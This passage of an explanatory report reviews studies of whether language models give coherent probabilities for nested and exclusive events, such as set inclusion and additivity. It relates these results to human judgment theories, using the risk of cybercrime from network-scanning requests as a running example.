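The 42% failure rate on narrower claims is only an upper limit on the rate of violations, because the strict rule counted every tie as a failure. The prompt made ties more likely by inviting moderate probabilities whenever the model was unsure. Counting ties as failures also lowers these averages, which look poor given that random numbers would pass about half the time.

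Another of their results suggests ties were fairly common. For the two GPT models, Freedman and Toni also averaged the most likely number tokens, weighted by their probabilities. GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 66% to 76% on narrower claims and from 74% to 83% on broader ones, and GPT-4o mini's rose by 8.5 and 5.4 points. Two weighted averages are almost never equal, so part of the gain probably came from breaking ties. The rest may have come from removing the randomness of sampled replies. Asking the models to think step by step made almost no difference, with average pass rates of 57.6% and 72.9%.

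Gemma broke set inclusion most often, but its average error on the broader claims was smaller than that of the two GPT models. This may be because Gemma gave most claims similar probabilities, which would make reversals frequent but small.

It is unclear why the models did worse on narrower claims than on broader ones. The extra detail in a narrower claim may have made it sound more plausible, or GPT-4o may have written narrower versions that were closer in probability to the originals than the broader versions were.

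### Invented scenarios and factual questions

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, found much lower violation rates in mostly newer models. Their benchmark uses short invented scenarios, mainly to test whether models overrate good outcomes. It also has a small set of conjunction items, which a model passes if it rates two events together as less likely than, or as likely as, one of them alone. An item might pair the probability that a student passes an exam with the probability that the student passes it and also wins a scholarship. The model sees one question at a time and answers with a whole number from 0 to 100 and a sentence or two of reasoning.

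In English, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 had no violations, Claude Haiku 4.5 had 5% and Mistral Large had 10%. These percentages come from few comparisons. The paper gives the size of the set as 50 items in one place and ten sets in another, and every rate in its tables is a multiple of 5%, which would fit 20 comparisons per model. If there were 20, a model with a true violation rate of 10% would still have about a 12% chance of having no violations.

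Across the original items and their translations into nine other languages, the average rate of violations was 0.5% for Sonnet, 2% for Gemini and 8.5% for Haiku, whose worst result was 15% in Chinese. The translations slightly strengthen the evidence that Haiku is less reliable than Sonnet on these items, but they reuse the same scenarios and so aren't independent evidence.

A model can pass these items and still be incoherent in other ways. When Cho and Koshiyama asked separately for the probabilities of success and failure in 60 other scenarios, Sonnet's two answers added up to only about 92% on average. When the evidence in a scenario grew stronger step by step, all five models also changed their probabilities in the wrong direction on 28% to 33% of comparisons.

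Matta and colleagues tested models on two-step factual questions, where a model's confidence in its answer to the full question should not exceed its confidence in its answer to the second step. Their main model, the open-weight reasoning model Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, broke this rule on 4.9% of questions when they took its confidence directly from its output, and on 31.0% when they measured confidence by how many of 16 sampled answers agreed.

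The lower figure probably understates how often models break set inclusion, since nearly all the reported confidence was close to 100%. The higher figure, 31.0%, may overstate it, because 16 answers give only a rough estimate of how often a model would repeat an answer. Suppose a perfectly coherent model would give its main answer 80% of the time on the full question and 85% of the time on the second step. With 16 answers to each, chance alone would put the two in the wrong order about 27% of the time. The 31.0% therefore probably includes a good deal of sampling error. It is also weak evidence about stated probabilities of events in the world, since it measures how consistently a model answers a factual question.

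### Forecasts from separate chats

Filbry and colleagues tested set inclusion on real forecasting questions with numerical thresholds. They wrote ten series of six questions on subjects such as the price of Bitcoin, attendance at baseball games and the review score of a Spider-Man film. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B, which doesn't reason before answering. They also included ten pairs of questions whose probabilities should sum to 100% and ten pairs of differently worded questions about the same event.

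When each question had its own chat, more than half of the scenarios failed for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the questions in a scenario were in one chat, Gemini failed three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma failed one.

Some of the reversals in separate chats were large. Qwen gave a 30% probability that Nvidia's share price would close below $140 on some day in 2026, and a 60% probability that it would close below $130. Gemma gave a 70% probability that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass, and an 80% probability that it would control at least 75%, the same kind of reversal Gemini had made.

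The failure rates in separate chats sound worse than they are, because a series fails if even one of its five steps between neighbouring thresholds is wrong. If those steps were independent, a reversal rate of 13% per step would make half of the series fail. Each model also had only ten series, so six failures would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

Rewording a question also changed the answers. Gemma gave a 60% probability that federal courts would "block" restrictions on postal voting and 70% that they would "strike down" the same restrictions. Filbry and colleagues treat the two questions as equivalent and count the gap as an inconsistency between paraphrases. Arguably it also violates set inclusion, because a court that strikes down a rule also blocks it, while a temporary injunction blocks a rule without striking it down. A ten-point shift from changing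 one verb is large enough to reverse the order of the probabilities for two neighbouring thresholds.

### A hundredfold spread across models

Andrews and Sarkar measured how far 15 models' answers were from coherence by asking about stock returns. They picked 50 random trading days between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day, making 100 cases. In each case, they gave the model the stock's daily returns over the previous 60 trading days, but not its name, and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range.

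The boundaries of the four bins were zero and one standard deviation on either side of it. The 14 events built from these bins include single bins, unions of two or three bins, and the complement of every event. These events form 91 pairs, of which 36 are nested and seven consist of an event and its complement. The arbitrage profit covers all these relations, so it doesn't measure violations of set inclusion alone.

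GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the most coherent, with an average profit of 0.0021 per unit staked. Its profit was at least 0.001 in 48 of the 100 cases, 0.005 in 15 and 0.01 in six. Rounding to four decimal places could have produced a profit of at most 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average profit of 0.1994, almost a hundred times as much as GPT-OSS-120B. The other models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

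To become coherent, GPT-OSS-120B's answers needed a largest change of about 0.2 percentage points on average, and Mistral Small's needed one of about 20.

These figures also limit how far the models can have broken set inclusion. The profit is at least half the size of any reversal, so the largest reversal in each case averaged at most 0.4 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 40 points for Mistral Small. Mistral Small's reversals may have been far smaller, or absent, because the same profit could come from giving an event and its complement probabilities that add up to 140%.

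The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence, with Brier scores from 0.1966 to 0.2157. Andrews and Sarkar found a statistically clear difference in coherence for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, but a clear difference in accuracy for only 32. The coherence and accuracy rankings were still similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some models may have had an unfair advantage in accuracy because their training data extended past the dates of the forecasts.

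Paleka and colleagues had found a similar link among models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several sizes of Llama 3.1. Forecasters that were more consistent on average across ten consistency checks also had better Brier scores, though some checks were of little use for predicting accuracy. Each check used 500 sets of questions, 200 based on prediction markets and 300 on news articles, but the expensive o1-preview got only 50 per check.

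Harder questions made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar showed it two stocks and added 16 events that combined their returns, the average profit rose by 0.0024, which is more than the model's score in the basic test. When they asked about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead, the profit was between 0.0070 and 0.0080. Forecasts of harm may be more like these harder questions, since they often concern distant events and combinations of steps.

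### What irrelevant notes do to the answers

In another experiment, Andrews and Sarkar placed one of seven short notes from the person requesting the forecast between the list of returns and the question. One note said that the person had had coffee that morning, and another that their phone battery was at 70%. Others said that they had invested about 10% of their savings in the company, that they were scared, that they felt optimistic, or that they loved gambling. The last said that the person knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

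At least six of the seven notes made the answers significantly less coherent, including the one about coffee. The notes about a gut feeling and optimism had the largest effects, and the largest increases in incoherence were about tenfold. A few of the notes might reasonably change a forecast, since someone could be optimistic about a stock for a good reason. But each note was the same for all 14 events, so even a model that changed its forecasts in response should have given coherent probabilities.

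The experiment doesn't show that the notes caused more violations of set inclusion. Suppose a model starts with coherent probabilities and moves each of them one twentieth of the way towards 70%. Every nested pair stays in the right order because both probabilities move by the same fraction of their distance to 70%, but the four single bins now add up to 109%. A bettor who stakes a quarter of a unit against each bin is guaranteed a profit of 0.0225, more than ten times GPT-OSS-120B's basic score. A small pull towards an irrelevant number could therefore explain the whole increase without reversing the order of any nested pair.

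Relevant information could have a similar effect. Naming the company made the answers slightly less coherent, and adding a news headline about it made them much less coherent. People who ask about a network-scanning tool would also mention who they are, what they want it for and how they feel about it. These details would differ from one question to the next, which could push the answers further apart than a single fixed note does. However, Andrews and Sarkar tried the notes only on GPT-OSS-120B, and other models may react differently.

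### Why the rates differ

The studies differ in almost every respect that affects a failure rate.

| Study | Events | What counts as one case | Ties | Failures or incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedman and Toni | General claims about the world | A pair | Fail | 42% for narrower claims, 28% for broader ones |
| Cho and Koshiyama | Invented scenarios | A comparison within a conjunction item | Pass | 0% to 10% in English |
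| Matta and colleagues | The model's own answers being right | A pair | Pass | 4.9% or 31.0%, depending on the readout |
| Filbry and colleagues, separate chats | Political, economic and other forecasts | A whole scenario, with six questions for set inclusion | Pass | Over 50% for almost every model and rule |
| Andrews and Sarkar | Stock returns | All 14 events together | Pass | Average profit from 0.0021 to 0.1994 |

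A single model could produce most of this range. If its underlying estimates were coherent but its answers had random errors of about five percentage points, it would almost never fail on conjunctions that are much less likely than the single event. But it would put two thresholds in the wrong order about 24% of the time when their probabilities are five points apart, and would fail on a series of six such thresholds more than 75% of the time.

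The form of the question probably matters too. In a conjunction item, the narrower question names both events, and this wording can lead a model to lower its answer. A question about 75% of Donbass has no such cue unless the model compares it with 70%. Questions about harm can take either form. "A ransomware attack on a hospital" adds an explicit condition to "a ransomware attack", while "at least 100 deaths" only changes the number in "at least one death". If this explanation is right, severity thresholds would produce more violations than types of victim, but no study has compared the two.

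Models also break set inclusion more often when asked the questions in separate chats. The same effect appeared in the stock-return test, where GPT-OSS-120B's profit fell almost to the level of rounding error when Andrews and Sarkar showed it all 14 events at once.

GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer on all five runs for 95% of the questions, so averaging its answers removed little of the incoherence. Unlike the invented model above, which fails only because its answers are noisy, GPT-OSS-120B fails mostly because its stable answers are inconsistent with each other.

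### Have newer models improved?

The failure rate was 42% on Freedman and Toni's narrower claims and 0% to 10% on Cho and Koshiyama's later items. Part of the difference may be real progress in coherence, but we can't tell how much from these figures, because the later test allowed ties, used different questions and may have involved as few as 20 comparisons per model.

Comparisons within a study are safer, because the questions and scoring stay the same. Freedman and Toni tested two generations of two model families and found a large improvement in only one. The pass rate rose from Gemma to Gemma 2 by 17 points on narrower claims and 27 on broader ones. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, it fell by half a point on narrower claims and rose by about two on broader ones, and both changes could easily be chance.

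The results from Filbry and colleagues suggest that newer models have improved more at applying the rule than at giving consistent estimates. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 did well in a single chat, but in separate chats both, like the older Qwen 2.5, still gave some narrower events higher probabilities than the broader events containing them.

Release date also did not reliably predict coherence in Andrews and Sarkar's test. GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, was more coherent than every other model they tested, including the newer Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They had chosen it for their main experiments because it did well in early trials on other data, and they caution that the ranking might change if the models were asked differently. Someone who wants consistent probabilities for nested harms would therefore have to test the model and prompt they plan to use, since a model that is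 recent or scored well on stock returns may still give inconsistent ones.

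## Why can sub-categories add up to more than the whole category?

A model can order every pair of nested categories correctly and still break additivity. Additivity requires the probabilities of exclusive sub-categories that together cover a category to sum to the category's probability. Suppose a model gives a 1% probability that the scanning request will contribute to a cybercrime. Someone then divides that outcome into ten exclusive types, based on which cybercrime results first, with "any other cybercrime" as the tenth. The model gives each type 0.3%. Each type is less probable than cybercrime as a whole, so all ten pairs satisfy set inclusion, but the ten probabilities sum to 3% instead of 1%.

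A bettor could buy a one-dollar ticket on any cybercrime for 1 cent and sell a one-dollar ticket on each of the ten types for 0.3 cents, taking in 3 cents. If a cybercrime occurs, the dollar the bettor collects on the first ticket covers the dollar owed on the ticket for that type, so the bettor keeps 2 cents whatever happens. The arbitrage profit is about 0.0018 per unit staked, which is small, as is usual for rare harms.

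Li and colleagues found this combination in Jev, a TypeSafe model that answers a question with a probability instead of text. They used 160 items, each with three labels of which exactly one applied. In 100 of them, Jev had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, it had to judge whether extracts from a medical paper support a yes, a no or no clear answer. When it was asked about each label separately, Jev's three probabilities summed to 1.14 on average and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items.

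In the same data, Jev mostly gave a subcategory no more probability than the category containing it. For example, a sentence that contradicts another can't also follow from it, so "the label is contradiction" should not be more probable than "the label is not entailment". Jev exceeded limits of this kind by more than five points in only 8.4% of checks. These probabilities are for labels of text, and one of the three labels must apply, so we can't use the figure of 1.14 to estimate how large the excess would be for a rare harm.

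### Nested harms in experiments on people

Psychologists documented such sums in people decades earlier. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler asked students how likely a randomly chosen death in the United States was to have various causes. The students gave natural causes 58% on average, but their averages for heart disease (22%), cancer (18%) and other natural causes (33%) summed to 73%. The gap was larger for unnatural causes, which got 32%, while accidents (32%), homicide (10%) and other unnatural causes (11%) summed to 53%. No sub-category had a higher average than its category, although accidents tied with unnatural causes as a whole.

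People can also judge a sub-category to be more likely than the category that contains it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of students for the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the following year. They asked another group about an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The geometric mean of the estimates was 2.2% for any flood and 3.1% for the one caused by an earthquake. The usual explanation is that the earthquake gives the flood a cause and makes it easier to picture than a flood "somewhere in North America."

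*Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (Johnson, Hershey and colleagues, 1993) reports the same reversal in prices. On average, people were willing to pay $14.12 for $100,000 of flight insurance against terrorism, but $12.03 for the same cover against death from any cause. Prices are weaker evidence about probability, because they also reflect how much people dread an event.

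Tversky and Koehler explained results like these by assuming that people judge descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. In their theory, each description has a support, a number that stands for the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The probability that A is true rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

where s is the support. If a category A consists of two exclusive parts, A₁ and A₂, the later version of the theory assumes that

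s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Listing a category's parts can raise its support by reminding people of possibilities they had overlooked, and judging each part separately can raise the total further. Suppose "a cybercrime" has a support of 1 and "no cybercrime" has a support of 99, so the judged probability of a cybercrime is 1%. If each of the ten types of cybercrime has a support of 0.3 when judged alone, a question that lists all ten could have a support of up to 3. The judged probability of the same event could then rise to as much as 3/102, or 2.9%, an increase called the unpacking effect.

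The formula also implies that when there are only two possibilities, their probabilities always sum to one, because both fractions have the same denominator. The sum can exceed one only when there are three or more possibilities. This difference is useful for testing the formula on models.

### Noise and sampling

Parts can also add up to too much without any vivid detail. Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, proposed that people estimate a probability by recalling cases and counting those in which the event occurred, and that they occasionally miscount one. Let p be the event's probability and d the chance of misreading a case. People correctly count an occurrence with probability 1 − d, and wrongly count a non-occurrence with probability d. The expected answer is therefore

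p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

This pulls every answer towards 50%. For rare events, nearly all the cases are non-occurrences, so nearly all the misreadings push the answer up.

Suppose a harm has a probability of 1% and consists of ten mutually exclusive parts of 0.1% each. If d is 0.02, the expected answer is 0.96 × 1% + 2% = 2.96% for the whole and 0.96 × 0.1% + 2% = 2.096% for each part. The expected answer for each part is still below that for the whole, so set inclusion holds on average, but the ten parts sum to 20.96%, about seven times the answer for the whole.

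With n parts, the excess is (n − 1)d, here 18 percentage points, regardless of how probable the category is. For a category with a probability of 50%, the parts would sum to 68%, an increase of about a third. An error that distorts moderate probabilities a little can therefore be much larger than the probability of a rare harm.

Single answers would also vary by chance, so someone who recalls 48 cases for each question would rate a given part above the whole about a quarter of the time. Averaging many answers would remove these reversals, but the parts would still add up to 20.96%.

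The Bayesian sampler, proposed by Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) in a paper of that name, leads to the same averages for a different reason. It assumes that people count correctly but know that a few cases are thin evidence. Someone who has recalled 48 cases without finding the harm shouldn't conclude that it never happens, so they combine the count with a prior, an assumption made before looking. If the prior is worth β imagined occurrences and β imagined non-occurrences, and the person recalls N cases, the expected answer is

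(Np + β) / (N + 2β)

With β = 1 and N = 48, a person who finds no occurrence answers 1/50, or 2%. The formula then gives 2.96% for the whole and 2.096% for each part, as before, because d and β/(N + 2β) play the same role.

Both theories can also produce the earthquake result if complex events lead to more errors (in the noise theory) or fewer recalled cases (in the Bayesian sampler), as Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) explain in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*. If the error rate d rises to 0.035 for a part with a detailed description, its expected answer is 0.93 × 0.1% + 3.5% = 3.59%, more than the 2.96% for the whole category. On this account, the complexity of the question causes the reversal, whether or not the detail is vivid.

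### Do models show the human pattern?

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied these theories to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. They wrote 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics, technology and society, including a major terrorist attack in the United States. They asked the models to state the probability of each event, and of combinations such as "A and B" and "A or B", by replying with only a number.

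They then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. One of these is a test of additivity:

P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B) = 0

"Rainy" and "cold but not rainy" can't both be true, and together they make up "rainy or cold", so their probabilities should add up to that of "rainy or cold". Under the noise theory, each answer contains an extra d, so adding the first two answers and subtracting the third should leave about d on average. A sum with two answers added and two subtracted, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), should average zero because the extra terms cancel. A sum with two more additions than subtractions should average 2d.

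All four models roughly followed this pattern, as people do, and within each family the larger model's results were closer to zero. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian sampler explanation because next-word prediction can be described as a kind of Bayesian inference. But they acknowledge that their data don't distinguish this explanation from one based on noise. The description also relies on an assumption about word sequences that they say may not strictly hold.

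Much simpler explanations would also fit this pattern. As Zhu and Griffiths point out, someone who answered 50% to everything would produce it in an extreme form, with sums of 0, 0.5 and 1. Moving answers part of the way towards one fixed number has the same effect. These results are therefore evidence that models from 2023 skewed their answers towards moderate numbers, but they don't help much in explaining why.

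The later results for Jev allow a sharper test, because Li and colleagues described the same event in two ways. With three labels, the noise theory predicts a sum of 1 + d, so the observed 1.14 implies d = 0.14. We can then predict the other answers:

| Statement | Coherent average | Noise theory with d = 0.14 | Jev's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label is X | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.380 |
| The label is Y or Z | 0.667 | 0.620 | 0.624 |
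| The label is not X | 0.667 | 0.620 | 0.674 |

The first row has to match, because it determined d. The match for "Y or Z" supports the theory, but the prediction for "not X" is five points too low, even though the two statements describe the same event. A constant misreading rate of 0.14 is also too high to explain Jev's answers. It would keep every average answer between 14% and 86%, yet some of Jev's answers were 1% or 99%, and repeating a question changed its answer by only 1.2 points on average.

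Support theory does not explain the excess well either. Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation missed a sum of one by 0.064 on average, while its probabilities for three labels missed it by 0.141. This resembles the human pattern, in which probabilities sum to about one for two possibilities and to more than one for three. But Li and colleagues trace both errors to the same excess of about 0.047 on each single label, counted once in the pair and three times in the triple. Support theory also predicts an unpacking effect, in which replacing "not X" with the explicit list "Y or Z" raises the probability. The replacement instead lowered it by 0.050 for Jev and by 0.063 for the token probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B.

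GPT-5 also differs from people in how it judges combined events. Imannezhad and colleagues asked it how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win various combinations of states in the 2020 presidential election, using personas matched to 553 people who had answered the same questions. GPT-5 sometimes rated two wins together as more probable than one of them but, unlike people, never as more probable than each win alone. Its answers for an event and its opposite summed almost exactly to 100%. Jhang (2026) reports in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* that the overall violation rates in this comparison were 18.8% for GPT-5 and 58.5% for people.

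Random noise should occasionally push the estimate for the combined event above the estimates for both of its parts, so the absence of this double error counts against noise as the explanation. Imannezhad and colleagues conclude that GPT-5's answers fit early quantum-probability models, in which judging one event changes the mental state used to judge the next and the double error cannot occur. A model that averaged the probabilities of the two events would never make the double error either. If it gave one win 80% and the other 40%, it would give both together 60%, which is above the 40% but below the 80%. The election had been over for five years when GPT-5 was tested, so GPT-5 may have been recalling results as well as estimating probabilities.

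Newer models seem fairly resistant to vivid detail. Jhang wrote short character sketches and asked models for the probability of a statement that fit the character, a less likely statement, and both together. In one sketch, Tomasz, 34, spends his weekends hiking with a camera and a bird guide. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% probability that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at high reasoning effort gave the combined statements lower probabilities on average than the less likely statements alone, as coherence requires. In four of the tested configurations, putting all the statements in one prompt lowered the combined probabilities by a further 2.3 to 3.4 points relative to the less likely statements.

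These averages give no sign that a fitting detail regularly leads these models to assign the narrower statement a higher probability. But they could conceal individual violations, and a bird guide is a less dramatic example than an earthquake.

### When the parts add up to too little

Some models err in the opposite direction, and a theory in which small probabilities are only inflated can't explain this. Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities for the three labels in the study by Li and colleagues summed to 0.71 on average, and to less than one on 132 of the 160 items. Noise with any d between 0 and 0.5 would make the expected sum greater than one.

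The model's verbalised probabilities for the same labels summed to about 1.03 overall, close to the coherent total of 1, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Asked in the same way for both kinds of text, the model gave probabilities that summed to about 0.91 for the pairs of sentences and about 1.22 for the medical papers.

*Latent Coherence*, Potash's seven-model test of the law of total probability, found opposite errors across models. The law is closely related to additivity, except that one computes each part by multiplying two answers. In one of Potash's invented items, newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close, and one paper may be careful or careless. The correct probabilities are as follows:

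| The paper is | Probability | Chance of closure in that case | Closure and this kind of paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 25.8% | 11.4% | 2.9% |
| Careless | 74.2% | 37.4% | 27.8% |

The two parts in the last column sum to 30.7%, so a coherent model that gives the other answers in the table must also give 30.7% when asked directly how likely the plant is to close.

*Latent Coherence* measures, in log-odds, the gap between the direct answer and the sum of the parts. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. On average, the sum was higher than the direct answer by 0.11 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and lower by 0.14 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.08 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the average gap was only 0.01. When the target was a claim with several components and the context described the evidence only in words, Gemini's sum was too high by an average of 0.32,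 and DeepSeek's was too low by 0.19.

If every model had the same underlying probabilities and only the noise rate d differed, the gap between the direct answer and the sum of the parts would have the same sign for every model. When d is small, the direct answer exceeds the sum by about d(2P − C), where P is the true total and C is the sum of the conditional probabilities. For the textile plant, 2P − C is positive (61.4% − 48.8%), so every model's direct answer should be slightly too high. A larger d would widen the gap but not reverse it. The models' gaps have different signs, which suggests that the models don't share one mechanism that differs only in strength. However, the gaps are small, and the models may also have interpreted the evidence differently.

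The typical direction of a model's errors is a poor guide to its individual errors. *Latent Coherence* found that the inconsistencies that remained after correcting for rewording noise mostly varied in direction from item to item. It also found that probabilities for the possible states of a hidden cause, such as a careful or careless newspaper, summed to within 0.02 of one for the median check in every model. This is encouraging evidence that sub-categories could add up correctly, but most of those causes had only two states, and small errors would have far more chances to accumulate across ten sub-categories.

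### Different readings of a category

A model can also interpret a category differently when the question names it than when the question lists its contents. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, tested this with Jev and Laya, a smaller open model with about 421 million parameters. The 2,500 inputs were factual questions, customer requests and commands to a voice assistant. For each input, Joy asked for probabilities over a list of broad categories and, separately, over a list of all the specific labels inside them. The probabilities of the specific labels in each broad category should add up to the probability that the model gave the category directly.

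Joy measured how far the two sets of probabilities differed using total variation, the share of probability that one would have to move between categories to make the sets agree. It averaged between 22% and 35% for Jev, depending on the dataset, and between 42% and 69% for Laya. Each list of answers had to sum to 100%, so if the specific labels in one category added up to more than that category's own probability, those in another had to add up to less. The study therefore shows serious disagreement between levels, but not a general tendency for sub-categories to add up to more than the whole category.

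One customer asked for help paying an electricity bill. Given the specific labels, Jev put 100% on "pay bill", which the dataset files under banking. Given the broad categories, it put 0% on banking and favoured "utility". The dataset seems to use "utility" for requests such as using a calculator, but in everyday English an electricity company is a utility. For a question about the colour of litmus paper in strong acid, Jev gave the correct specific label 97% and the broad category containing it only 9%.

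In both cases, the narrower label had a much higher probability than the broader one, which violates set inclusion as well as additivity. But the model seems to have used the everyday meaning of a name, so the categories may not have been nested as it interpreted them. A list of harms could cause the same confusion, for example if a model treated a ransomware attack on a hospital as a threat to public health and left it out of "cybercrime".

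There are probably other causes besides different readings. Joy changed the instructions, the number of options and their order at the same time. Just reordering the specific labels moved an average of 6% to 17% of Jev's probability and about half of Laya's. Laya's software also adjusts how extreme its probabilities are based on the number of options, which would create a mismatch between a short list and a long one even if the model interpreted both perfectly.

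### A final number that departs from the reasoning

A model might produce consistent estimates in its reasoning and then give a final answer that doesn't follow from them. For instance, its reasoning could put ransomware at a tenth of cybercrime, yet its final answer could be 1% for both. This error would occur in the last step, whereas noise and sampling affect the estimates themselves.

*Latent Coherence* describes a related failure. In one item, models received counts of batteries from two production lines and had to estimate how likely a battery was to keep its capacity if charged slowly, whichever line it came from. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered every component question correctly, and those answers implied 60.5%. Its direct answer was 67.35%, the rate among the batteries that technicians had charged slowly, most of which came from the better line. GLM 5.3 made the same kind of mistake about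 fast charging. But each model gave its answers in separate chats, so neither contradicted reasoning it had just written.

More reasoning didn't make the answers more coherent. In *Latent Coherence*, when a model reasoned for longer under one wording of a question than another, the gap between its direct answer and its parts was neither clearly larger nor smaller. But writing out the steps can make answers much more accurate on problems with a calculable answer. Jhang found that asking four models for a short calculation cut their average error from 5.05 to 0.76 percentage points on problems about updating a probability, so their final numbers must usually have followed the steps. Forecasts of harm have no agreed calculation to follow. Testing this explanation would require comparing each stated probability with the reasoning in the same reply, which none of these studies did.

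### Rounding and a lowest answer

For rare harms, the way a model writes small numbers may matter more than how it estimates them. Rounding and a habitual lowest answer are easy to confuse, because both produce figures such as 1%, but they have opposite effects on the 1% harm with ten parts of 0.1%:

| Cause | Whole | Each part | Sum of the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Noise with d = 0.02, or a Bayesian sampler with 48 cases and β = 1 | 2.96% | 2.096% | 20.96% |
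| Rounding to the nearest whole percentage | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Never answering below 1% | 1% | 1% | 10% |

Rounding to the nearest whole percent turns parts below 0.5% into zero. It can also inflate the sum, since ten parts of 0.6% would each round up to 1%, but the error is at most half a point per part. If a model never answers below 1%, probabilities under 1% can only be inflated. When the whole is also reported as 1%, each of these parts ties with it, so every pair of part and whole passes the set inclusion test.

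Jev gives probabilities to two decimal places and has a minimum of 0.01. In 4,320 attempts, Li and colleagues never saw a yes/no answer below 0.01 or above 0.99. With three labels, rounding and the minimum can explain only one or two percentage points of the 14-point excess. But if a category had ten sub-categories, each with a probability of 0.1%, the minimum alone would raise their sum from 1% to at least 10%.

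A model that writes its own numbers has no fixed minimum, but it can use the same few values repeatedly. Qwen3.8-27B used eight different values in 960 verbalised answers, and 70% of the answers were either 5% or 95%. If it gave 95% to one of three labels and 5% to each of the others, the sum would be 105%, while any label and its negation could still sum to 100%. Writing 5% for "unlikely" can therefore produce the pattern that support theory predicts, even without unpacking or noise.

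The model data fit explanations based on a question's wording and format better than one general theory of noise or vivid detail. Jev's errors changed with the form of the statement, and some of Jev's largest contradictions involved ambiguous category names. Qwen's errors changed with the readout and the type of text. For rare harms, a large excess seems most likely to arise because models habitually give no answer below some minimum, and even a small minimum exceeds the probability of many sub-categories. This is an inference from how models write numbers in other tasks, since none of these studies asked about sub-categories as rare as 0.1%.

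## How much should a stated probability change as a category widens?

A model satisfies set inclusion if it answers 1% for a ransomware attack and 1%, 0.5%, or 0.000001% for a ransomware attack on a hospital. But these answers imply that hospitals suffer all ransomware attacks, half of them, or one in a million, and at most one of these shares can be right.

### The conditional share

If category A lies inside category B, then

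P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B)

The ratio of the two probabilities should therefore equal the conditional share, P(A given B). If 5% of the ransomware attacks in question hit hospitals, a model that assigns a probability of 0.5% to a ransomware attack should assign 0.025% to one on a hospital. The 5% has to come from evidence about whom criminals attack, not from the rules of probability.

A model's probabilities can be in the right order and still imply badly wrong shares for the narrower categories. If it answers 2%, 1.99%, 1.98% and 1.97% for the four harms in the scanner example, it passes every test of set inclusion but implies that 98.5% of the crimes would be ransomware attacks on hospitals.

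The ratio of the two probabilities is often easier to check than either one. To find out whether scanning requests have a 0.5% chance of contributing to a ransomware attack, someone would have to follow thousands of users for a year. Incident records already show roughly what share of ransomware attacks hit hospitals. But the records have to cover the right cases. Much of the cybercrime that police record may involve fake invoices, for which a network scanner is of little use, so ransomware's share of the cybercrimes that follow scanning requests may be well above its share in police figures.

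Another option is to ask the model for the share. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposes testing forecasts with Bayes' rule, which requires that

P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A)

With nested categories, P(B given A) is 1, so the rule reduces to the equation for the conditional share. Suppose a model's stated probabilities are 1% for a ransomware attack and 0.9% for a ransomware attack on a hospital, but its stated share of ransomware attacks that hit hospitals is 5%. The two probabilities satisfy set inclusion, but they are inconsistent with the 5% share, which implies a probability of 0.05% for an attack on a hospital.

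### Many independent requests

A question also becomes broader when it covers more cases. Let p be the chance that one request contributes to a crime, and suppose the requests are independent, so that what happens with one has no bearing on the others. The chance that none of n requests contributes is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(at least one contributes) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the probability p that a single request is harmful is one in a million, the probability of at least one harmful request is about 1% for 10,000 requests and 63% for a million. As long as n × p is small, the probability for n requests is close to n × p, so ten times as many requests make the harm almost ten times as likely. The growth slows as the probability approaches 100%. A million requests include one harmful request on average, but sometimes they include two or three, and 37% of the time they include none.

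The calculation matters when estimating how often a widely used model will produce harmful outputs, because a harm that is very unlikely in any one conversation can be almost certain to occur in at least one of them.

### One campaign behind all the harm

Requests may also share a cause. Suppose they can contribute to a crime only if a certain criminal group is running a campaign, and there is a 1% chance that the campaign exists. If it does, each request has a chance of one in 10,000 of contributing. The overall chance for a single request is still one in a million, but the formula becomes

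P(at least one contributes) = q × [1 − (1 − r)ⁿ]

where q is the chance that the campaign exists and r is the chance per request if it does.

| Number of requests | Independent requests | One campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.095% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.63% |
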